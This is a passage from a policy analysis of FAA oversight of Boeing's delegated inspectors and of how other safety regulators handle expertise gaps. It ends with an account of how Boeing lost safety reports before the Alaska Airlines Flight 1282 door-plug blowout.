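The law also bars the FAA from delegating work on safety-critical design features until it has verified the assumptions about how people will respond to them. Under this rule, the FAA would have had to check Boeing's assumption that MAX pilots would react to a false MCAS activation within four seconds. Finally, Congress repealed an authority that might eventually have let manufacturers certify their own designs, an arrangement the FAA had presented as a possible next step after the ODA.

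The FAA was slow to carry out parts of the law. It missed a September 2021 deadline for a review of whether it had enough technical staff. It did not issue a notice on interference with unit members until September 2022. The notice required companies to report allegations of undue pressure to the agency. In June 2023, two and a half years after the law was enacted, Boeing published procedures that complied with the notice, according to DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024).

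The law left unit members on the company's payroll. An FAA advisor can notice that a unit member has stopped pointing out problems, but the company still decides whether she gets a raise.

### Pressure at GE

Richard Kucera's account shows how a company can pressure a member of its ODA unit without asking for a false finding. Kucera led a division of the unit at GE Aviation, which makes aircraft engines. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had identified 20 to 30 discrepancies in the GE9X, an engine for Boeing's 777X. GE had to resolve them before it could add the engine to its production approval.

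According to Kucera, GE then threatened to fire him. His supervisor put him on a "coaching plan", which warned that he could lose his job if his performance did not improve. Kucera thought the plan made him responsible for the condition of the engines he inspected for the FAA. In May 2021, he asked whether he would also "own" the plan for getting another engine, the Catalyst, through its inspections, and his supervisor said yes.

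If Kucera understood the plan correctly, he would have been judging his own work on the FAA's behalf, and every fault he found would have counted against him as a GE employee. The supervisor applying company pressure was also the lead administrator of GE's ODA unit, who was supposed to protect unit members from it.

Kucera also described unit members having too little time for FAA work. GE had only one unit member for this kind of inspection in Prague, where it was developing the Catalyst, and ordinary company duties took up too much of that person's time. When managers elsewhere kept unit members busy with company work, Kucera had no authority to overrule them.

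This is one man's account of a dispute with his employer, and GE may have had other complaints about his performance. But he gave the committee the written coaching plan, which listed the GE9X among his "significant performance issues". The dispute took place in 2021, after the reform law passed, at a company that played no part in the MAX scandal.

### Pressure at Boeing

In August 2020, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $1.25 million over its ODA. Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020) reports that the FAA accused at least four managers at Boeing's South Carolina factory of pressuring or interfering with members of the ODA unit. Boeing said it would not tolerate any undue pressure.

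The FAA then looked at Boeing's unit more broadly, interviewing 32 Boeing employees between May and July 2021. Of those who responded to its survey, 35% raised concerns about undue influence. If the respondents were the 32 interviewees, about 11 people raised concerns. The unit had about 1,400 members at the time. The sample is too small to show how common the problem was, and the FAA planned a larger, anonymous survey.

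The interviews are more useful for showing how the pressure worked. One unit member described meetings in which Boeing brought in an expert to explain why the member was wrong and why the FAA need not be involved: "This is something I have to stand up to often." Another said that when it was unclear whether a part broke the rules, the company took advantage of the uncertainty to keep deliveries on schedule. Neither described an order to approve something unsafe. An engineer who repeatedly has to defend the same position may eventually stop doing so, but the inquiry did not establish how often that happened.

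The expert panel that the 2020 law ordered did a much larger study. It reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, and held over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees. Its February 2024 report contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations on Boeing's safety culture, its SMS and its ODA.

The panel found that Boeing's reorganization had reduced opportunities for retaliation but left some, particularly in decisions about salaries and furloughs. Some unit members reported that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they hadn't asked for. Boeing had also trained its staff on interference and appointed an ombudsperson for unit members. The panel asked Boeing for data on whether its measures were working, but Boeing supplied none.

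The measures against interference also made some unit members and design engineers reluctant to discuss whether a design met the rules, in case an argument counted as interference. This weakened one of the main advantages of using company employees, which is that they can talk easily with designers.

The panel's evidence is much broader than the 2021 inquiry's, but it is mostly qualitative and doesn't show how many unit members suffered retaliation. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews, which may have made them more guarded.

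FAA staff also complained to the panel that, in some cases, FAA managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and the unit members, without consulting either. In those cases, Boeing's employees had apparently been stricter than the FAA's managers. More FAA control over unit members would not have helped, because the FAA's managers were the ones who gave way.

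Other FAA employees asked unit members for information beyond their formal role, about suppliers, quality control and problems with aircraft already in service. An understaffed agency has a reason to use its contacts inside the company this way, but doing so turns them into informants without giving them any authority to report on those subjects.

The problem continued after the panel began its work. In September 2025, the FAA proposed further fines of $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case, a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit pressured a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The unit member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with standards, according to KSL's *FAA proposes to fine Boeing $3.1M over widespread safety violations*.

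The FAA said the fine was the largest the law allowed. Boeing later paid it, but Ryan (2026) reported in *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* that the payment was not made public at the time.

### How the FAA handled the allegations

The Department of Transportation's inspector general examined 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had reported to the FAA. The FAA had closed only 14 of them, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been open for an average of more than 454 days.

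Boeing and the FAA both caused delays. Before June 2023, Boeing took almost six months on average to tell the FAA about an allegation. It then began reporting allegations within seven days, but kept leaving out details the FAA needed to judge Boeing's own investigation. The FAA added a second layer of review, which extended its internal time limit from 30 days to 75. A unit member who reports pressure and hears nothing for a year, while working for the same managers, has little reason to report it again.

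### Who checks the factory?

The inspector general also found serious weaknesses in how the FAA oversaw Boeing's production. The FAA was required by its own rules to audit Boeing and its suppliers 54 times over three years, and it carried out more than 300 audits. But final assembly of the 737 and 787 alone involves more than 6,800 processes, and the FAA kept no full record of which ones its inspectors had audited. Inspectors often chose processes they knew from experience. They rarely worked outside the first shift from Monday to Friday, so they could miss tasks Boeing did at night or on weekends.

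Inspectors usually treated the problems they found as isolated. They recorded 107 violations in inspection and testing at the 737 factory and classified three as systemic. One of the violations they treated as isolated involved faulty work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft.

The FAA also did not require its inspectors to review first article inspections, in which a manufacturer checks early parts to show that its process can make them correctly. Only one of the 787's seven fuselage sections had a complete first article inspection, and it was the only section without reported manufacturing errors, though seven sections are a small sample. One supplier did not do a first article inspection until the 534th section it made. The FAA did not know about the missing inspections until the inspector general asked.

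The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) found a more basic conflict of interest in some of Boeing's fabrication and sub-assembly operations, where employees could inspect their own work. The FAA conceded that this appeared to be an inherent conflict.

### Taking back the final inspection

The FAA had already stopped letting members of Boeing's unit issue airworthiness certificates, for the 737 MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022. FAA managers told the inspector general that unit members are most likely to face pressure at this final inspection, because the certificate is the last thing Boeing needs before it can deliver the aircraft. Boeing had been able to present an aircraft to its unit members at any time, but the FAA made it schedule inspections in advance.

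In August 2023, FAA officials asked to return the job to Boeing. The official who drafted the request said that the quality of Boeing's aircraft had steadily improved. The inspector general analyzed that official's own data on the 737 and found the reverse. The average number of problems per inspection had risen by 0.091 a month between December 2020 and July 2023:

0.091 × 31 months ≈ 2.8 more problems per aircraft

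The figures contradict the claim of steady improvement, but they don't prove that quality got worse, because more thorough inspectors would also have found more problems. For the 787, the FAA officials had only three inspections as evidence. They also did not know that colleagues were investigating allegations of undue pressure in Boeing's unit. When the inspector general asked for the FAA's criteria for returning the authority, the agency said the criteria existed but could not produce them.

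Senior officials had not yet approved the request in January 2024, when a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. An earlier photograph, taken after repairs at Boeing's factory, shows the plug closed with bolts missing from three visible positions.

Boeing had delivered that aircraft about two months earlier, when only FAA employees could issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, so the FAA must have certified it. The final inspection did not catch the missing bolts. An independent inspector at the end of the line is unlikely to catch a fault that later work has probably covered up. Somebody would have had to look at the door plug before the mechanics closed up the cabin wall, or notice that the record of the work was missing.

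### Why the FAA gave it back

In September 2025, the month it proposed the $3.1 million in fines, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks. On July 17, 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could issue all airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and 787 from July 20. It said the two sides' inspections had produced "comparable production quality findings" over the previous eight months.

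The decision covers only finished aircraft. Inspectors check whether each one matches the approved design, but don't reassess whether that design is safe. Every early MAX with the original MCAS matched its approved design, so a perfect final inspection would have passed them all. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) says the FAA restored Boeing's "full authority to certify that its planes are safe to fly", which a reader could easily take to include the design. Boeing's unit members had kept their role in design approval, and the FAA had renewed the whole ODA for three years in May 2025.

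Alternating weeks was a sensible trial and a clear improvement on the 2023 request. FAA managers had said in 2023 that they couldn't tell whether Boeing's measures against undue pressure worked until unit members resumed final inspections. The trial let them find out while the FAA still inspected about half of the aircraft. If unit members had been approving aircraft without inspecting them properly, they should have reported noticeably fewer problems than the FAA's inspectors did. The results were similar, which is decent evidence that unit members were not missing many common, visible defects.

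The results tell us much less about rare defects. Focal News puts 737 production at 42 a month, which over eight months would give each side about 168 aircraft. Suppose that one aircraft in 200 has a serious fault that FAA inspectors always catch and Boeing's always miss. The chance that none of the FAA's 168 aircraft has the fault is

(199/200)¹⁶⁸ ≈ 43%

In that case neither side would report such faults, so their findings would look the same even though one side could not detect those faults. The trial also can't reveal faults that both sides overlook, such as missing bolts behind a cabin wall.

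Boeing also had good reason not to pressure its unit members during the trial, because it wanted the authority back. That restraint would be harder to keep up when Boeing is behind on deliveries and the FAA no longer inspects every other week. In November 2026, Boeing was struggling to raise 737 production from 42 a month to 47 and preparing to cut about 2,500 jobs from its commercial workforce.

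The FAA's announcement gives no defect counts and does not define "comparable". After FAA officials misread their own data in 2023, the inspector general recommended that the agency set specific, measurable criteria for returning the authority, and the FAA agreed. Publishing the figures would let others check whether the FAA met those criteria. The FAA could also re-inspect a random sample of aircraft that unit members have already passed, without telling them in advance which ones, and keep doing so after the trial ends. This would compare the FAA's inspections with the unit members' on the same aircraft.

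There is still a good argument for the July decision. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said inspectors would spend more of their time finding risks earlier in the manufacturing process. The door plug accident suggests they are more useful there, provided the FAA actually moves them and fixes how it chooses what to audit.

On November 2, *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the FAA had ordered inspections of 787s because records of production checks were missing, raising concern that lightning could ignite a fuel tank. This is another problem that an inspector might not see on a finished aircraft, but it doesn't show that Boeing's unit members did worse final inspections than the FAA.

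The inspector general announced a new audit of the FAA later that month. It will examine how the agency oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers in the United States and abroad. The inspector general last audited this oversight in 2008. The new audit will also cover the FAA's recently revised method for assessing risk at manufacturers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* (2026), from the German outlet airliners.de. That could show whether the FAA now sends its inspectors to the right parts of the factory. The announcement does not list delegation to unit members as a subject.

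## How have regulators outside aviation coped with gaps in expertise?

The FAA made up for its shortage of engineers by relying on Boeing's. Regulators of other industries have handled similar shortages in other ways. The US car safety agency borrowed engineers from NASA. Inspectors at the US offshore drilling agency learned much of their job from the companies they inspected. European governments left the approval of medical devices to private firms that manufacturers choose and pay. The US nuclear regulator keeps its own inspectors at every power plant. This gives it the best view of companies' daily work, but even this arrangement has failed.

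### Toyota and the engineers from NASA

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars before they go on sale. It sets performance standards, and manufacturers certify that their own cars meet them. The National Academies' *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, a 2012 review that NHTSA commissioned, explains that the agency does not evaluate how manufacturers check their software. The standards do not cover most of a car's electronics. NHTSA mainly looks for defects once cars are on the road, largely by reading drivers' complaints.

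From 2003, Toyota owners petitioned NHTSA about cars that sped up on their own. Some suspected the electronic throttle, which replaces the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine with sensors, wires and a computer. In its first four investigations, NHTSA concluded that drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal. In 2007 its analysts noticed a different pattern, in which cars accelerated at high speed and kept going, and traced it to loose rubber floor mats that trapped the pedal. Toyota recalled the mats, but in August 2009 a mat trapped the pedal of a Lexus near San Diego, and four people died. Toyota issued a second recall to reshape the pedals, and in January 2010 it recalled pedals that stuck because of friction.

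Many people still blamed the electronics, and NHTSA couldn't persuade them otherwise. According to the National Academies, its electrical tests on a Lexus had been limited. For example, testers placed a strong magnet near the throttle and found that the engine idled faster but the throttle did not open wide. NHTSA officials also told congressional staff that the agency employed no electrical or software engineers. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood insisted that it had the experts it needed. WardsAuto's *DOT's LaHood Grilled by Congress on NHTSA Abilities, Toyota* reports that he told a House hearing that some of its 125 engineers had electrical expertise. Both descriptions of the staff could be true, but some electrical expertise is not enough to analyze throttle software.

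NHTSA therefore turned to NASA for help with electronic control systems and fail-safe design, as the U.S. Department of Transportation told Congress in May 2010. NHTSA had also borrowed experts in the 1980s, when the Audi 5000 drew 556 complaints of sudden acceleration per 100,000 cars, about 20 times the average. Researchers from another part of the Transportation Department concluded that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal, perhaps because the layout was unfamiliar.

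In February 2011, NASA engineer Michael Kirsch said the team had found no evidence that faulty electronics caused large unintended accelerations, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went further, saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas," IEEE Spectrum reported. According to NASA's report, however, failing to find an electronic cause did not prove there was none, because no reasonable amount of testing can rule out every error in software that complex.

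The dispute continued after NHTSA borrowed engineers from NASA. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a firm that investigates product hazards, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outside experts to check how the two agencies reached their conclusions. In 2013, an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash after a software expert testified to serious flaws in the throttle's code. The case shows that another expert could examine the same system and disagree with NASA, though one verdict doesn't overturn NASA's finding.

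NHTSA's conclusion was still probably right, and the National Academies found that the agency was justified in closing the throttle investigation. Software engineers would not have found the problem with the floor mats any sooner. Missing information was part of the problem. In 2014, Toyota admitted that it had misled customers about the mats and the sticking pedals, and paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal case. NHTSA's lack of expertise mattered mostly because the agency could not rule out the electronics on its own and show the public how it had done so.

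A lack of skill did more harm with General Motors' ignition switches, which could slip out of position while a car was moving and disable the airbags. In 2007, NHTSA had a police report on a fatal crash that linked the switch to the airbags, but its investigators overlooked the link. General Motors did not recall the cars until 2014. The Department of Transportation's inspector general then found that staff size and training, among other problems, had persistently hampered NHTSA's search for defects, according to Work Truck's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015).

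The National Academies advised NHTSA to convene a standing panel of outside experts in software, electronics and human factors, and to take part when the industry writes its own safety standards. They had not expected it to hire specialists in every field. Occupational Health & Safety's *More Auto Oversight Needed After Toyota Sudden Acceleration Problems, Panel Says* (2012) reports that NHTSA said it had already begun to strengthen its expertise in electronics. The National Academies also considered whether NHTSA should review designs in advance, as the FAA does. They thought such an expensive change was not justified at the time, but that self-driving cars might one day justify it.

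### Judging cars that drive themselves

Self-driving cars now carry paying passengers, and NHTSA has fewer people to oversee them. The agency had grown by 30% under President Biden, to about 800 employees, before it laid off 4% of them in February 2025, as Shepardson (2025) reported in *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Laid Off 4% of Staff, Spokesperson Says*. The losses included almost half of the team that oversees the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Washington Post reporting that Ionescu (2025) summarizes in *NHTSA Cuts Could Make Roads More Dangerous*. More people left later. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) gives a reported figure of 554 active employees in January 2026, down from a peak of 790 in 2024:

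(790 − 554) ÷ 790 ≈ 30%

If the agency had grown by 30% to reach 800, it started with about 615, so it is now probably smaller than it was before the expansion. These figures cover all employees and don't show how many are software engineers. The agency's parent department may not know whether its staff have the right skills. Some years ago GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the department had not fully assessed this in key areas such as cybersecurity. GAO's *DOT Priority Recommendations*, from 2026, still lists gaps in skills and staffing as a problem, though it names the FAA rather than this agency.

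NHTSA is still working out how to test automated driving. In a report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) describes research on simulation, track tests that mix real and virtual objects, and an independent trip recorder. The recorder could be especially useful because it would give the agency a record of a car's behavior independent of the manufacturer's sensors. At the time of the report, NHTSA was also finalizing its "introductory research" into the AI techniques that these cars use.

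Standards for automated driving are further off. According to the Office of Management and Budget, a planned rule would begin by asking the public how to assess the technology. The U.S. Department of Transportation promised the first safety standards for the competency of automated vehicles in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, from September 2026. NHTSA's record suggests a long wait. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered it to issue 22 rules, and by 2022 it had issued six, all late.

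Meanwhile, NHTSA has to judge individual faults. In November 2026, it was investigating whether a software fix by the robotaxi company Waymo had worked, because of reports that the cars were still illegally passing stopped school buses. The inquiry covers nearly 2,900 vehicles, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Identifying these violations doesn't take software expertise, and cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, had recorded some of them. Judging whether a fix will work at the next unusual bus stop is much harder, because NHTSA has to understand what Waymo tested and why those tests missed the problem.

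Regulators also need to work quickly, because a company can change its software many times during one investigation. Motor1 reports that auditors sampled 35 NHTSA investigations from 2018 to 2021 and found that 33 missed the agency's own deadlines of a year or less. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants the agency to act before problems occur and has called for deep technical collaboration with industry. Collaboration seems sensible because the agency has so much to learn, but it will be learning mainly from the companies it regulates.

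### Drilling inspectors who learned from the companies

On April 20, 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Department of the Interior. Its inspectors had visited the rig less than three weeks earlier and reported no violations.

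At the time of the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the US Minerals Management Service had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, or roughly one for every 55. The presidential commission on the disaster found that the agency's resources had not kept up as companies drilled in deeper water. Almost half of the inspectors who answered a survey thought they had not received enough training, and some said they relied on company representatives to explain the technology they were inspecting.

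The agency's engineers also had gaps in their expertise. A rig's last defense is the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that should cut the drill pipe and seal the well in an emergency. Companies had to show MMS that their preventers could cut the pipe. The preventer on BP's well failed to seal it, and the MMS engineer who had approved the drilling permit testified that he had not asked for evidence that it could cut the pipe and had not known he was supposed to.

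More training would have fixed that omission, but it might not have prevented the explosion. In the last hours before it, the crew ran a pressure test to check whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back the oil and gas. The results pointed to a leak, but the crew explained them away. MMS rules did not require this test or specify how to interpret it, so even an excellent inspector would have had no rule to enforce, and he would have had to be on the rig that evening to intervene.

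MMS lacked expertise and also had a conflict of interest. It policed drilling while leasing the seabed to oil companies and collecting the government's share of their revenue. Some of its staff were also too close to the industry. Interior's inspector general found that an inspector in Louisiana had examined a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company.

By October 2011, the Interior Department had split the Minerals Management Service (MMS) into separate offices for revenue, leasing and safety. The split removed some of the conflict of interest but did not train any inspectors. Other changes did more for expertise. Congress let the department pay petroleum engineers up to 25% above the normal government scale and raised companies' inspection fees. The department also required offshore companies to have safety management systems, and later to have outside auditors check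 them.

The commission had wanted more, including a safety agency whose director would serve a fixed term, so that political appointees could not easily override technical decisions. It also warned against relying on the American Petroleum Institute for technical standards. The institute wrote many of the standards that MMS adopted as rules, but it also lobbied for the industry.

### Approval bodies that manufacturers choose

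In the European Union, the maker of a medium- or high-risk medical device usually takes it for approval to a "notified body", an organization, often a private company, that a national government has authorized to check devices. Its staff are more independent than the members of Boeing's unit in that they don't work for the manufacturer. But the manufacturer chooses and pays the body, and can take its business elsewhere. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a hip implant with dangerous flaws and found a notified body prepared to approve it.

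A notified body can miss serious fraud, as happened with the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP had approval to fill its breast implants with medical-grade silicone gel, but it filled most of them with a cheaper industrial silicone. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008. TÜV Rheinland announced every visit in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptured implants. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

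TÜV Rheinland could have found someone able to tell one silicone from another, but it never tested the implants. It also never examined PIP's business records, which might have shown that PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel. The law didn't clearly require either check. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, though they had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. A notified body that checked more than the law required would have cost its client more and might have lost the business.

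The EU had by then decided to tighten the law. Rules that took effect in 2021 require notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. Experts from other countries help to vet the bodies, and independent panels review the assessments of some of the riskiest devices. These changes address the weaknesses that PIP exploited, although manufacturers still choose and pay the bodies. The rules also created a shortage of capacity to review devices, because fewer bodies qualified and each approval took more work. In 2023, the EU gave manufacturers of existing devices until as late as the end of 2028 to get new approvals, so that hospitals would not lose products they needed.

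### Inspectors who live near the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) generally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They live nearby, have an office on site and can go almost anywhere in the plant without notice. The NRC began the program in the late 1970s and expanded it after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Residents read the operators' logs, sit in on planning meetings and watch repairs and tests, so they can learn about a leaking valve before anyone writes a report on it. Workers can also bring them concerns in person.

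Inspectors who see a plant's staff every day tend to become friends with them, and may grow reluctant to make trouble for them. The NRC therefore normally moves resident inspectors after seven years at most. They cannot own shares in the companies they inspect, and they report to a regional office, which also sends specialists to check subjects that residents don't know well. But with rotation, each new inspector needs time to learn the plant, and some good candidates won't want to move their families every few years.

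The NRC bills each plant for its inspectors' time, at roughly $300 an hour including overhead. If two residents each spend 1,500 hours a year on inspection, the cost is

2 × 1,500 × $300 = $900,000 per plant

That comes to just under $50 million a year for the 54 or so US sites with operating reactors. The hours are an assumption, but the total is clearly small next to the plants' revenue. The model suits an industry with a few dozen large sites. It would cost far more to cover every factory that makes car parts or medical devices.

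Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid from the cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Inspectors had known about the acid deposits but had not grasped how serious they were. The plant's operator had also given the NRC false information, for which it later paid $28 million. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had let the plant postpone an inspection partly to spare its owner the expense, which comes close to regulatory capture.

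An inspector's findings are of little use if the agency isn't free to act on them, and the White House tightened its control over the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2025. In February, President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit major rules for White House review. In May, he told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its rules and reorganize, with staff cuts. In June, he fired one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. Nearly 200 employees had reportedly left by mid-year.

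Supporters of these changes say the NRC had become so slow and cautious that it held back a safe source of energy. Many in Congress agreed at least in part. A 2024 law with broad bipartisan support directed the agency to license reactors more efficiently, but it also made it easier for the NRC to hire specialists and pay them more. The agency could plausibly do the same work faster with better-paid experts, but trying to do it faster with fewer experts is riskier.

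### Which remedies fix which problem

| Remedy | Does it supply skill? | Does it supply information? | Does it add dependence on industry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed experts | Yes, while they stay | Only what the agency can obtain for them | Little, if they come from government |
| Resident inspectors | Partly, since most are generalists | Yes, about daily operations | Some, through familiarity |
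| Fee funding | Only if the agency spends it on experts | No | Little if the law sets the fee, a lot if companies choose whom to pay |
| Higher pay | Yes | No | Less, since fewer staff leave for industry |
| Outside technical bodies | Yes | Sometimes | Depends on who funds and runs them |

The term "fee funding" is misleading because it covers two very different arrangements in which industry pays for its own oversight. A nuclear plant has to pay the NRC and can't switch to a more lenient regulator, but PIP could have punished its paid inspector, TÜV Rheinland, by taking its business to a competitor. Even a compulsory fee gives companies an argument for cutting the regulator's budget, though they have to make that argument to Congress in public.

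Higher pay helps regulators get skilled staff, and it should make future jobs in industry less tempting. But a well-paid engineer still sees only the documents the regulator receives, and higher pay would not have exposed the silicone that PIP hid.

Of the five approaches, only resident inspectors reliably bring in information the company did not choose to send. They are best at catching things a person can see or overhear, such as a skipped test or a worried mechanic. A resident inspector at Boeing might well have heard about the MCAS simulator test that the company kept from the FAA. It is less certain that the inspector would have understood its importance, as Davis-Besse shows. Some AI developers now host embedded assessors on a similar principle, though by agreement rather than legal requirement.

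Borrowing experts works better for a one-time question, such as whether a particular throttle is faulty, than for self-driving cars, whose software keeps changing after the experts leave. A standing panel of the kind the National Academies proposed would stay in place longer. The NRC has had one for decades, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which reviews reactor designs and publishes its advice. In May 2025, Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee to the minimum the law requires.

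Using outside experts also takes some expertise, because someone has to recognize that a question is beyond the agency and then judge the answer. According to Automotive Fleet, the inspector general's 2011 audit found that NHTSA's defects office had no systematic process for deciding when to call in outside help. In the Toyota case, it was mostly Congress and the public who noticed that NHTSA needed outside help.

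## What becomes of safety reports made inside a company?

Employees see much more of what goes on in a factory than a resident inspector or a borrowed engineer does, so a regulator needs employees' concerns to reach someone who will act on them. At Boeing, employees and auditors spent years reporting problems with how the company recorded the removal of parts. In January 2024, an unrecorded removal led to a hole in the side of an airliner in flight.

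Boeing had answered many of those reports, but mostly with reminders and more instructions. Neither the company nor the FAA made sure these worked. Aviation also has schemes that offer leniency in return for reports. They bring in a lot of information, but a regulator that is too lenient can end up protecting the company, as happened with Southwest Airlines in 2007.

### Where a report can get lost

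A mechanic who finds seven latches on a cargo door instead of eight has to choose a channel for her report. Someone then has to investigate it, record it where others can find it, and tell her the result, and a manager has to pay for any fix. In February 2024, the FAA's expert panel on Boeing reported weaknesses at most of these steps.

In 2019, Boeing launched Speak Up, an online portal for confidential reports about product safety, quality, workplace safety and ethics. Boeing's safety management system documents describe it as a preferred way to report, but employees preferred to tell their managers. They told the panel that they did not know which of the company's reporting systems to use, and many doubted that Speak Up would keep them anonymous.

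Reporting a concern to a manager is often sensible, because a manager can stop a job the same afternoon. But the panel could not verify that managers dealt with these concerns systematically, and it found that managers did not consistently enter them in the safety management system (SMS). If five mechanics each report a missing door latch to a different manager, all five doors may get fixed without anyone learning that the work instructions are wrong.

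The manager might also be the wrong person to investigate. At Boeing, managers who decided pay, promotions and discipline could be assigned to investigate safety reports, including those from their own part of the company. If the mechanic thinks workers are skipping latches because of a schedule her manager set, she may keep quiet. The panel found that some employees hesitated to report for fear of retaliation. Unit members, who face undue pressure over their findings for the FAA, had similar worries.

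Boeing did not consistently tell employees what had become of their reports. An employee who hears nothing can't tell whether the company fixed the problem, rejected her concern or lost her report. She also can't correct an investigator who misunderstood her.

Even small losses at each step add up. Suppose that four-fifths of reports survive each of four steps: reaching a usable channel, getting a fair investigation, entering the central record and leading to a decision. The share that survives all four is

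0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

The figures are invented, and the panel did not measure how many reports Boeing lost.

Executives also had only a modest direct incentive to act on reports. The panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4% of Boeing's annual incentive award for 2022. A serious accident would presumably have reduced other parts of the award too, but a report that prevents an accident doesn't show up in the company's results.

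### The door plug on Flight 1282

Some 737 MAX 9s have openings in the fuselage for extra emergency exits. Airlines that fit fewer seats don't need these exits, so their planes have door plugs instead, panels about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high that fill the openings. Four bolts keep each plug from sliding upward and out of its fittings.

On January 5, 2024, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 lost its left door plug at nearly 15,000 feet, about six minutes after taking off from Portland, Oregon. The escaping air blew open the cockpit door and pulled the shirt off a 15-year-old boy, whose mother thought he had gone through the hole. The two seats closest to the hole were empty. The pilots landed about 14 minutes later. All 177 people on board survived, eight of them with minor injuries.

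The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reconstructs what happened at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. The events began on September 1, 2023, when Boeing staff recorded five faulty rivets next to the plug. Spirit AeroSystems, which supplied the fuselage, had to replace them. Five days later, a Spirit contractor recorded that he had replaced them, but Boeing's inspectors found that someone had only painted over them. The contractor said he had confused the aircraft with another one. Spirit then declared the damage acceptable, and Boeing disagreed.

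Boeing's inspectors had done their job well up to this point. But to replace the rivets, someone had to open the door plug, which meant taking out its four bolts. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for putting the bolts back and called for an inspection afterward. On September 17, someone noted in the factory's message log that the record had to be written before any removal. The plug was open by the next morning, although nobody had written the record.

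The NTSB could not establish who opened the door plug. The member of Boeing's 24-person door team who usually did this job was on leave. Investigators interviewed four of his colleagues, who had each worked on 737 doors for less than two years and had never opened a plug. None of the employees who gave statements said they knew who had opened this one. Boeing kept security video for only 30 days, so there was no recording to check.

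On the evening of September 19, when nobody from the door team was on duty, someone closed the plug without putting the bolts back. The next day, a quality inspector signed off on the rivet work. She checked that other people had signed for each step, but she did not look at the aircraft. The paperwork she checked did not show that anyone had opened the plug, and the cabin wall already covered it. Over later flights, the plug moved upward until it came free.

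Because the record was missing, whoever closed the plug had no instructions, and no inspector knew to check the work.

### What Boeing already knew

Boeing's instruction on removing parts was more than 50 pages long. It linked to several other instructions and had more text on when workers did not need a removal record than on when they did. Boeing substantially revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. One executive told the NTSB that when workers failed to follow the instruction, the company tried to clarify it or add information, so it became more and more complex.

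The company had several kinds of warning:

- Internal auditors found an unauthorized removal on the 737 line in November 2021 and poor identification of removed parts in October 2022. They found similar problems on other production lines.
- Employees filed 35 Speak Up reports about the instruction between January 2019 and April 2024, though some of these may have come after the accident.
- Boeing made nine self-disclosures to the FAA between 2018 and 2023 that involved the instruction, and the FAA found seven more violations itself. One self-disclosure concerned a wing panel that had come off in flight.

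Thirty-five reports over 64 months is about one every eight weeks. A manager who saw only one or two of them could easily have taken them for isolated complaints.

Boeing responded by issuing 12 quality alerts about the instruction from 2020 through 2023, most of them reminding staff of the rules. One went out on July 24, 2023, eight weeks before the date on which investigators know the plug was open. In June 2023, Boeing also began a formal risk assessment of removals under its SMS, but it had not finished when the accident happened. The NTSB concluded that the SMS was immature and did not proactively identify the risk. This is fair because, although Boeing had identified the general problem by then, it had started the assessment in response to repeated violations and too late to help.

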